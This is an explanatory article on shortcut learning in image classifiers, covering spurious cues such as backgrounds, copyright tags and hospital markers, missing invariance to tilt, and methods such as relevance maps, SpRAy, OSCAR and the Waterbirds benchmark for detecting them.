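# Right answer for the wrong reasons: incidental cues, tilted stop signs and the failure of learned object recognition

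## What a classifier learns, and when it is right for the wrong reason

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cow" or "camel". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an algorithm sets from labelled examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. A classifier can give the right answer for a reason that has little to do with the object. If almost every cow in the examples stands on grass, the rule "green ground means cow" works well for similar pictures but fails for a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or sometimes Clever Hans behaviour. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, trace the second name to a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans had learned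 to respond to his questioners' faces, and he failed when he could not see them.

### How training works

A developer starts with a large set of labelled images. The network takes in an image and outputs a score for every class. A loss function compares the scores with the label and returns a number that is close to zero when the correct class has a high score and large when a wrong one does. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the training images. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation.

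The labels are the only guidance the network gets about the task. The label "cow" does not specify which part of a photograph is the animal, or that cows have legs and horns, so the network can lower its loss by using anything in the picture that helps predict the label.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They label the two classes +1 and −1 and shift each feature so that it averages zero. A feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average. The classifier computes a weighted sum of its features, and the simplest version of the loss is minus the average of the label times that sum. This loss takes into account only how useful each feature is, so a tail has no advantage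 over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which training pictures were altered by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that an existing classifier took each one for some other class. Each picture was then relabelled with that other class, which made the whole set look mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on these pictures still reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, and it could only have used a signal that people cannot see.

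Several rules can also fit the same training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the stars and moons could appear anywhere.

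The good score came from an in-distribution test, the usual way of grading a classifier. The developer shuffles the collected images, sets some aside, trains on the rest and measures accuracy on the ones set aside. Shuffling ensures that the test images resemble the training images, including their incidental regularities. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that shuffling throws away useful information. If images from different places or cameras were kept separate, developers could see which regularities hold everywhere and which vary with the source.

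### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature belongs to the object and still predicts its class when circumstances change. A spurious feature predicts the class in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features and performs well on data like the training data. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, exposes the shortcut.

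These definitions are informal, and "need not do so elsewhere" carries a lot of weight in them. A precise version comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a paper on choosing optimisation algorithms whose definition works just as well for images. Split the input into two parts, c and s, and write y for the label. Then c is the core feature and s the spurious feature if two conditions hold:

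- in training, s and y are dependent given c;
- in deployment, s and y are independent given c.

During training, the background gives information about the label beyond what the animal's shape provides, but it adds none once the classifier is in use.

The definition is simple, but it leaves out cases that most people would want to include. In the star and moon pictures, shape fully determines the label, so position adds no information once the shape is known. Position therefore does not meet the first condition and does not count as spurious, even though the network relied on it and failed. The second condition has a similar gap. Suppose the link between background and label reverses in use, so that cows mostly stand on sand. Unless shape alone determines the label, the background still carries information about it, so the background is not "independent" and does not count as spurious either.

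Other definitions have other gaps, and the field has not settled on one. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three views of a shortcut that they treat as complementary: a feature that works well on familiar data but fails under a shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the image can overturn. Their own proposal requires a core feature to match the label without exception, which rules out most things one can measure in a photograph. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, bases its definition on attributes that are "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues reply that a spurious feature can correlate perfectly with the label, and that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious.

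In practice, researchers use the term "spurious correlation" even more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 machine-learning papers by the reason or reasons each gave for objecting to a correlation.

| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
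| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The last row is surprising, because "not causal" is what "spurious" means in statistics. Neglecting that meaning makes some sense, though. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon affects both and neither causes the other, so statisticians would call the correlation spurious. But the correlation is also stable, so a program that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

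A cue is worth learning only if it will keep working, which depends on the task and on where the classifier will operate. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the animal the distraction. They also separate correlations that exist in the world, such as cows spending their time on grass, from those that careless collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears on the pictures of only one class. Better sampling can remove the signature correlation from the data, but it doesn't change where cows are found.

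### An example with numbers

Take the cows and camels again, with equal numbers of each. Suppose the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. Suppose also that the classifier can extract one cue from the animal itself, such as whether it has a hump, and that this cue agrees with the label in 90% of the images, because some camels face the camera and some cows stand in front of a mound. The two cues' errors are independent.

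On an in-distribution test of 1,000 images, a rule based on the background gets 950 right and a rule based on the animal gets 900, so anyone choosing by test score picks the background rule.

A classifier that gives both cues their ideal weights gives exactly the same answers as one that uses only the background. On average, both cues are right in 855 of the 1,000 images and both are wrong in 5. Only the background is right in 95, and only the animal cue, the hump, is right in 45. The cues therefore disagree in 140 images, and the background is right in 68% of those, so the best policy is to follow the background whenever they disagree. The hump affects only the classifier's confidence, which is above 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they don't.

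In a setting where the background is unrelated to the label, such as a zoo, the background rule's accuracy drops to chance, 50%, while the animal rule's stays at 90%. In general, the background rule's accuracy equals the share of images whose background matches the label, so it beats the animal rule only when that share exceeds 90%.

The average conceals how lopsided the performance was from the beginning. Here are the same two rules by group, where a group is a combination of class and background:

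| Group | Share of training images | Background rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 47.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Camel on sand | 47.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Cow on sand | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |
| Camel on grass | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |
| Average, in-distribution test | | 95% | 90% |
| Average, background unrelated to label | | 50% | 90% |

The background rule misclassifies every cow on sand, which lowers its overall accuracy by two and a half points. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst, reveals the failure, at 0% against 90%. Researchers now commonly report it alongside the average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also uses it, on held-out validation data, to choose which version of a model to keep. Someone must define the groups in advance, and the measure reflects only the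 particular images in them. When the same paper changed the mix of species within the smallest group of Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs, the worst-group accuracy of one rival training method fell by about 34.7%.

The arithmetic is simplified, but trained models behave much as it predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained networks to classify them as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped the label at random in a quarter of cases, so a rule based on the digit alone could be right at most 75% of the time. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. A rule based on colour alone would have scored about 85% and 10%,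 so the ordinarily trained network was following the colour most of the time.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the same set-up to two yes-or-no inputs and calculated the rule that ordinary training reaches. The rule gives some weight to both inputs, but its answer always matches the colour, just as the answer of the ideal classifier above always matches the background.

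Making the object a better predictor than the background is not enough to ensure that a neural network relies on the object, although the example suggests it would be. Networks also favour features that are easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) shows this using artificial data in which a feature's reliability as a predictor of the label and its ease of extraction could be varied separately. When a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature was right 85% of the time but much easier to extract, networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistics justified. The same happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square when the less reliable shape took up more of the image. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than animals do, so a network might still fail to recognise the cow on the beach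 even if the figures in the example were swapped, with 95% for the animal and 90% for the background.

Using context can still be reasonable. People do it too, as *Spawrious* (2023) points out, and a grey lump in a river is more likely to be a hippopotamus than the same lump in a car park. According to that paper, the harm arises when the spurious feature is enough to produce the answer with no object there. Geirhos and colleagues mention such a case, in which a network could describe an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

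### Two faults that look alike

A classifier that scored 95% in the laboratory and fails in the field may be relying on a cue that has stopped being informative, as when it recognizes cows by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. It may also have a different fault: it never learned that some change, such as the tilt of a stop sign, is irrelevant.

A road-sign classifier may fail on a tilted stop sign even if it uses only the sign's core features: its outline, colour and lettering. If the training images all show signs upright, from straight ahead and in daylight, the classifier is trained on those features in only one orientation. The outline and lettering are still visible when the sign is tilted, but the classifier may not recognise them. Two rules that give identical answers on every upright sign and differ only on tilted ones will have the same training loss and the same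 test score on upright images, so these measures can't show which rule handles tilted signs correctly.

The classifier lacks invariance, which means giving the same answer when an irrelevant property, such as the angle of view, changes. The developer has to decide what is irrelevant. An upside-down picture of a cow still shows a cow, but a left-arrow sign turned upside down becomes a right-arrow sign. A classifier can also be too invariant. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks whose answers stay the same even when almost everything a person would use to identify the image has changed.

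Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students that helps to distinguish the two faults. The joint probability of images and labels is the product of P(X), how often each kind of image occurs, and P(Y|X), how likely each label is given the image. Either term can change. If P(X) shifts to images unlike any in training, as with the tilted sign, there is no reason, without further assumptions, to expect the classifier to classify them correctly. With the cow, the probability of the label given the background alone has changed, because sand used to indicate "camel" and no longer does. This distinction holds only for individual cues. Given the whole image, a cow on a beach was always a cow, and one of the students argues that P(Y|X) usually stays the same for images labelled by humans.

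A classifier with either fault can score very well on in-distribution data and later give a confident wrong answer. Telling the faults apart takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time. If the answer changes when researchers paste the same upright cow onto sand, the classifier was using the background. If it changes when they rotate the cow and leave the background alone, the classifier lacks invariance to rotation. Rotating the whole photograph is a poorer test because it also turns the background, putting the sky at the side. Geirhos and colleagues point to ObjectNet, a test set that controls background, rotation and viewpoint so that researchers can separate their effects.

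Some researchers class failures under rotation and failures under a change of background together as shortcut learning. This is reasonable, since a network may treat "upright" as one more cue, but the two failures need different repairs. The usual remedy for missing invariance is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images, such as rotated ones, under the same labels. Rotated copies of cows on grass still show grass, so they don't help the network recognize a cow on a beach, and extra photographs of upright cows on beaches don't help it recognize a tilted cow.

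Tanaka and colleagues tried augmentation when predicting how well optimisation algorithms will perform. It improved predictions on altered test cases for every set of algorithms they studied, but on unaltered cases it lowered R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, by as much as 0.31.

### When the classifier is part of a car

A wrong label is only one reason a self-driving vehicle might do the wrong thing. Engineers commonly divide driving software into three stages, although some newer systems merge them into one network. Perception identifies and locates objects, prediction estimates what each will do next, and planning chooses the vehicle's action. Suppose a car passes much too close to a cyclist. A bystander could not tell which stage had failed. Perception may have labelled the cyclist a post, so prediction estimated that it would stay still, and planning left a small gap that would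 be fine for a post. The later stages then worked properly on a wrong label. Or perception may have labelled the cyclist correctly and prediction estimated that she would swing out around a parked van, but planning went ahead with the pass because its settings put too much weight on keeping up speed. Better training images would not have prevented that error.

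## Horse photographs and chest X-rays: finding out which cue a classifier uses

A classifier outputs only scores, and a score does not show which part of the picture produced it. Researchers have three main ways to find out. They can compute a map of how much each part of the image contributed to the answer, test the classifier on images collected somewhere else, or edit a picture and see whether the answer changes. In a case that is now a standard example in the field, researchers used both maps and edits to study a classifier's response to photographs of horses.

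### The tag in the corner

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, which researchers used for years to compare classifiers. In 2016 Sebastian Lapuschkin and co-workers reported that one classifier recognised some horses by a photographer's copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the case in full and adds a way to search for similar ones.

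They compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network, with a deep neural network. The Fisher vector classifier describes the edges in many small patches of the picture, summarises those descriptions for the whole image and for seven areas within it, and adds up the summaries using learned weights. The deep neural network was trained first on ImageNet and then on photographs from PASCAL, a much smaller collection.

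The two models did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which reaches 100 when a classifier ranks every picture containing a horse above every picture without one, was 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 for the network. The Fisher vector classifier, the older model, did much worse across all 20 classes, averaging 59.99 against the network's 72.12. Its result on horses looks too good in hindsight, but an investigator comparing scores would have looked instead at the classes where the two models differed most, which included birds, dogs and sheep.

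To see what the scores depended on, Lapuschkin and colleagues made attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the model's answer, as calculated by a particular method. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score for "horse" and passes it backwards through the model as "relevance". Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit holds 8 points of relevance and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. Every pixel ends up with a share, and the shares add up to the original score. Pixels with a positive share supported the answer "horse", and those with a negative share counted against it.

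The network's relevance was concentrated on the horse and its rider, but in some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's was on the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the collection and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, which came from the same online source. Users of the benchmark had missed the tags for almost a decade. Because the tags were on the test images as well as the training images, relying on them raised the test score.

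The maps suggested a cause, and edited pictures confirmed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow and added the tag to that. The Fisher vector classifier answered as follows:

| Picture | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Horse | Not a horse |
| Sports car on a meadow | Horse | Not a horse |

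In all four cases the answer depends on the tag rather than the animal, much as Clever Hans responded to his questioners' faces instead of the question. But removing the tag from the horse picture barely changed the neural network's answer.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag and the network did not. The Fisher vector classifier treats areas of the image separately, which makes it easy to give a large weight to whatever keeps appearing in one corner. Also, PASCAL is small, while ImageNet has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so the network already had features that respond to horses. Both explanations are plausible, but the models differ in both design and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference mattered.

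The Fisher vector classifier had a similar problem with boats, which it recognised mainly by water at the bottom of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". In some pictures, boats in front of the horizon even counted as evidence against the label "boat", because they hid part of the water.

### Sorting the maps in bulk

The classifier must have used other cues besides the tag, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and a model that relied on the tag alone could not have scored 80. Finding those other cues by hand would mean reading hundreds of maps and noticing what they had in common.

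Lapuschkin and colleagues automated most of this work with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a map for every picture of a class, shrinks each map to a coarse grid (20 by 20 in their main analysis), and links each map to the few that resemble it most. It then looks for groups of maps that have many links to each other and few to the rest.

The number of groups comes from a matrix L = D − W, where W records which maps have a link and D counts the links of each map. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, L would have exactly four eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled form of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

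For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's maps fell into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, so the classifier did sometimes use the horse. In two others it lay on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. In the last it lay on wooden hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions, where many of the photographs were taken. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves, the tag groups did not appear, and the neural network's maps formed a single group. The four groups therefore reflect how this classifier worked, and sorting the pictures could not have revealed them.

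SpRAy also revealed that the neural network, which had done well on the horse test, used an incidental cue for aeroplanes. The network accepts only square pictures, so its developers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and in one group of aeroplane maps the relevance was in the padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye without noticing the padding.

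A person still has to judge whether each group is a problem. Two groups of ship pictures might differ only because the classifier relies on sails in one and a wheelhouse in the other, and both are parts of the ship. The judgment is easy when the relevance is concentrated on a tag, but much harder when it covers half of a medical scan.

### Chest X-rays and where they came from

Medical images carry traces of where and how they were taken. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists several that diagnostic models have used. The pneumonia classifiers that Zech and colleagues studied in 2018 relied on which site had taken the X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied COVID-19 classifiers whose cues included text on the image and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. Other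 models relied on chest drains, or on the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. Relying on chest drains is particularly problematic because doctors insert them after finding something wrong, so the model will do worst on the patients who still need a diagnosis.

The hospital is a useful cue because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from a referral hospital, where 30% of the patients have pneumonia, with 1,000 from a screening clinic, where 2% do. A classifier that can tell the two sites apart but uses no information from the lungs will score every referral X-ray higher than every clinic X-ray.

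If we draw one patient with pneumonia and one without from the pool, the patient with pneumonia has the higher score 55% of the time, an equal score 43% of the time, and a lower score under 3% of the time. Counting ties as half, the classifier's area under the curve (AUC), a common measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is 0.76. Within either site, and at any third hospital, its AUC is 0.5.

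An in-distribution test on the pooled images would give the 0.76. A developer could expose the problem with the same images by scoring each site separately. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise argue against shuffling data from different sources together. Most real models would use the lungs as well as the site, so their scores elsewhere would fall but stay above chance.

Testing at an outside hospital is the obvious check, and it measures what a buyer of the system cares about. It is weaker evidence about which cues the model uses, because many things change at once. The new hospital may have a different make of scanner, older patients, milder cases or different rules for writing "pneumonia" in a report. A fall in accuracy could come from a shortcut, from missing invariance or partly from the labels. A good result doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a model that relies on a marker will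 still do well if both hospitals put that marker on X-rays from the same kind of ward.

A more controlled experiment changes only the link between the cue and the disease. Achara and colleagues used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, to train networks to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They chose 10,000 training images in which the patient's sex almost always predicted the diagnosis: 4,975 showed women with fluid, 4,975 men without it, 25 women without it and 25 men with it. In the 1,000 test images, sex and diagnosis were unrelated. ResNet50, a standard network, averaged about 66% accuracy on the test images but only 26% in its worst group, well below chance.

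In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues repeated this with a milder imbalance, using 500 images in each of the two rare groups. ResNet50's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between its best and worst groups, compared with 12 when it was trained on the same number of images split equally among the four groups. All the X-rays came from the same collection, so a difference in scanners or wards can hardly explain the extra 29 points. This design works only if someone suspects a particular attribute and has recorded it for every patient.

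### Why an edit is better evidence than a map

An attribution map is the output of one formula applied to the model, and other formulas give other maps, so it is imprecise to say, as researchers often do, that a map shows "where the model looked".

Lapuschkin and colleagues showed this with networks that had learned Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled players dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. As training went on, layer-wise relevance propagation assigned more and more relevance to the tunnel. The researchers also made gradient maps, which show where a small change to the picture would alter the output most. These maps gave the tunnel no weight and peaked around the ball rather than on it.

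Both maps are correct. Relevance propagation divides the network's score among the pixels, whereas a gradient measures how the score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. But an investigator with only the gradient maps might have concluded that the tunnel played no part in the classification.

Sorting test images by what they contain is not a much more reliable way to identify the cue. The neural network's success at finding horses seemed to depend on whether the picture contained a hurdle, which would suggest the same fault as the Fisher vector classifier's, but its relevance maps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider. Photographers tend to take jumping horses from the front and in mid-air, so pictures with a hurdle also show the horse in an unusual pose, which may explain the difference. Painting out the hurdle while leaving the horse unchanged would help to show whether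 the hurdle or the pose was responsible.

Edits can separate causes in this way because a trained classifier always gives the same picture the same scores. If two pictures differ only in a tag and get different scores, the tag caused the difference. A map leaves the picture unchanged, so it can only suggest which edit to try. A test at another hospital changes many things about the pictures at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

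This reasoning depends on the edit changing only one thing, which is hard to achieve. To remove a tag, someone has to paint something in its place, and the patch may have its own edges or texture. Blanking out a larger area creates a picture unlike any in the training set, and the classifier may fail on it for that reason alone.

In their 2026 experiments, Achara and colleagues divided each chest X-ray into 256 cells and covered 32 of them, choosing the cells that their maps linked to the patient's sex, the cells linked to the disease, or random cells from outside the most strongly sex-linked ones. The table gives the results for ResNet50 with two versions of the maps, one computed for each image separately and one averaged over images with similar maps.

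| Cells covered | Change in gap, single-image maps | Change in gap, averaged maps |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to sex | −11.8 points | −5.9 points |
| Linked to the disease | +6.2 points | +5.4 points |
| Random | −2.1 points (± 7.9) | −5.7 points (± 8.6) |

A smaller gap is better. With the averaged maps, covering the sex-linked cells reduced the gap by 5.9 points, but covering random cells (last row) reduced it almost as much, so this is not good evidence of a shortcut. The single-image maps did better, but the random result varied so much between the four trained networks that even a reduction of 11.8 points is not decisive. With a vision transformer, another type of network, covering the sex-linked cells from the single-image maps widened the gap by 3.2 points. Achara and colleagues call these tests inconclusive and warn that masking can cause a distribution shift.

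An edit that doesn't change the classifier's answer is also hard to interpret. The cue may be irrelevant, or the picture may contain a second cue that leads to the same answer. If a horse picture had a tag and a hurdle, the Fisher vector classifier might still label it "horse" after an investigator removed either one. The investigator would have to remove them separately and together to distinguish these explanations.

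The car on the meadow shows that the tag can produce the answer "horse" in that picture, but not how often the tag decides the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing horse pictures across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without one, while the network did about equally well on both. This comparison has the usual weakness of sorting, but together with the edits it is strong evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relies on the tag.

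### Cues that nobody can see

Some cues are invisible to people, so an investigator cannot test for them by painting them out. Achara and colleagues cite 2022 work by Gichoya and colleagues, which found that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image in which experts can see no sign of it. Networks can also predict sex from brain scans, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably. If such an attribute is correlated with the disease in the training data, the network can use it as a shortcut, and no one will spot this by reading maps.

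A network can carry information about a patient's sex without relying on it for the diagnosis, so finding that information inside the network is poor evidence of a shortcut. Investigators look for it by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the patient's sex from the numbers in the network's last layer before the answer. The probe worked very well on both X-ray networks, with an AUC of 0.924 for the ResNet50 trained on heavily skewed data and 0.909 for the one trained on balanced data, although the network trained on balanced data did much better in its worst group.

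Achara and colleagues propose a different test, called OSCAR, which compares three networks:

- the network under investigation;
- a reference network that learned the same diagnosis from data in which the attribute and the disease are roughly unrelated;
- a network that learned to predict the attribute itself, such as sex.

For each network they compute attribution maps on the test images, divide every map into the same regions, and rank the regions from most to least important. They then take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one list of ranks per network. The lists are A for the network under investigation, B for the reference and S for the sex predictor.

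Correlating A with S directly would be misleading, because all three networks probably give little weight to the black corners of an X-ray, and that alone would make their lists similar. So OSCAR first predicts A from B by linear regression and keeps the residuals, then does the same for S. The test statistic is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, called a partial correlation. A high value means that where the investigated network differs from the reference, it tends to give more weight to the regions that matter for predicting sex.

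On the heavily skewed X-rays, this correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for a second network, InceptionV3. On brain scans used to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. The significance test for these figures is probably too generous. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the correlation is at least as high. But neighbouring regions in a smooth map have similar ranks, so high correlations arise by chance more often than they do in the shuffles.

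Achara and colleagues provided a better reason to take OSCAR seriously when they varied the training data. They raised the number of images in each rare group from 25 to 2,000 in steps, keeping the total at 10,000. Worst-group accuracy rose, and the partial correlation on X-rays fell towards zero. This method edits the training set instead of a picture, and it can show that a link in the data causes the failure even if nobody knows what the cue looks like. It takes a lot of computation, because each step requires training another network.

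Achara and colleagues also used the maps to adjust the network's internal signals, turning down those from regions that OSCAR had linked to the attribute and turning up those from regions linked to the task. This left the weights unchanged, unlike the retraining methods that Müller and Berens (2026) compare in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. For comparison, they repeated the adjustment with maps whose values they had moved to the wrong places.

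| Task and network | Worst group before | With OSCAR's map | With a scrambled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Hair colour in faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Fluid in X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Fluid in X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the researchers had tied blond hair to women. There the map clearly picks out regions that matter. On X-rays it hardly helps, and for InceptionV3 the worst group did slightly worse than before. This is disappointing because OSCAR was developed to deal with invisible cues in medical images. Achara and colleagues suggest that fluid does not appear in one fixed place, which makes a single map for all patients imprecise. The cue for sex may also be spread so widely that turning down any one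 region does not remove it.

OSCAR needs a label for the suspected attribute on each image, and enough data to train the reference network. It also assumes that the images line up, so that a region in one shows the same thing as that region in the next. Faces and chest X-rays roughly line up, and brain scans do after processing, but holiday photographs of horses would not. The map also shows only where the evidence lies, so a doctor who sees a bright region over the lower chest still doesn't know what property of the image the network has picked up.

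### Several shortcuts in one collection

Taking a median over all images can also hide shortcuts. If a network uses one region in half of the X-rays and a different region in the other half, the combined list may show neither clearly.

The 2026 paper by Achara and colleagues therefore keeps a pair of maps for each image, one of the regions linked to the attribute and one of the regions linked to the task. It treats each pair as a mixture of a few recurring patterns, eight in the main experiments. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique, finds the patterns and estimates how much of each is in every image. This continues the idea behind SpRAy but limits the patterns to one named attribute, whereas a SpRAy group could reflect anything the model does.

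On chest X-rays, the patterns for sex were concentrated around the shadow of the breast and in lower areas outside the lungs, while those for the disease lay on the lungs. In the ten face images that best fitted one pattern, nine of the people were men and eight had blond hair. Blond men were rare in the training data, and the network got nine of the ten images wrong. The paper displays the patterns with the most errors, so this error rate shows how bad a group can be but is a poor guide to the typical group.

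For a fairer test, Achara and colleagues used images that had played no part in finding the patterns. They estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test set and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained clearly more than a fifth of the errors in all five collections they tried, which also included birds, skin lesions and tissue samples. A hospital with time to check only some of a model's answers could use such a ranking to choose which.

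Adjusting signals inside the network gave cleaner results than covering parts of the picture. For the vision transformer on X-rays, turning the sex-linked regions down and the disease-linked regions up narrowed the gap between groups by 12.8 points and raised accuracy by 3.2. Turning down random regions did not change the gap on average. For ResNet50, the same adjustment narrowed the gap by only 0.1 points with the averaged maps and by 5.2 with each image's own map. Results on tissue samples and skin lesions were also mixed. The unwanted cue there was the medical centre or the source of the image, which can appear as a slight difference in staining, colour or sharpness across the whole picture rather than in any one region.

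All of this starts from an attribute that someone has already thought of. Slice discovery methods don't need one. They search for groups of images on which a model makes unusually many errors, though they don't explain why. Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery to find candidate attributes, such as a scanner or a ward, and then testing each one with their own method. SpRAy doesn't need a named attribute either, but someone has to recognise what a group of maps has in common. None of these methods covers cues that are both invisible and missing from the records. A test on images from elsewhere can still reveal that something is wrong, but it won't identify the cue.

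## Birds on land and water: why training settles on the background

A classifier trained to recognize animals can do badly on pictures from a new place. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave outdoors to photograph whatever triggers their heat or motion sensors. Because the camera never moves, every picture from one location has nearly the same background. The study used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those ten on other days and on pictures from nine new locations. A second network did the same task on pictures cropped to the animal.

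| Pictures | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubles at new locations, even though the species are the same, and it still does when the images are cropped to remove most of the background. The experiment measures this failure well but doesn't establish its cause. The background is a plausible cause because each location has its own mix of species, so a network that recognises the location can guess the animal. But a new location also brings a different camera, different light and animals at other distances.

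The same paper shows three photographs of cows, with the labels that a commercial recognition service gave them. The service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for one seaside photograph included no animal, and those for the other included "mammal" but not "cow". Three chosen photographs illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the camera-trap pictures, combining them with pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across regions.

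### A dataset with a known shortcut

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a collection of images in which the background was the only cue they tied to the label. They started with bird photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, "waterbird" and all the others "landbird". Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class got the matching background.

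The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, 56 of which show waterbirds on land. The other three group sizes below are estimates based on the 95% split.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbird | about 180 | about 3,500 |

The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, which gives enough images to measure accuracy in the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues weight the average accuracy they report to match the training mix.

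A ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the mix, so getting 40% of them wrong would lower the average by about half a percentage point.

The 60% figure depends on the set-up. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.8% after tuning the training settings for the worst group. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 32.2% and average accuracy of 88.8% for networks trained from scratch, without ImageNet.

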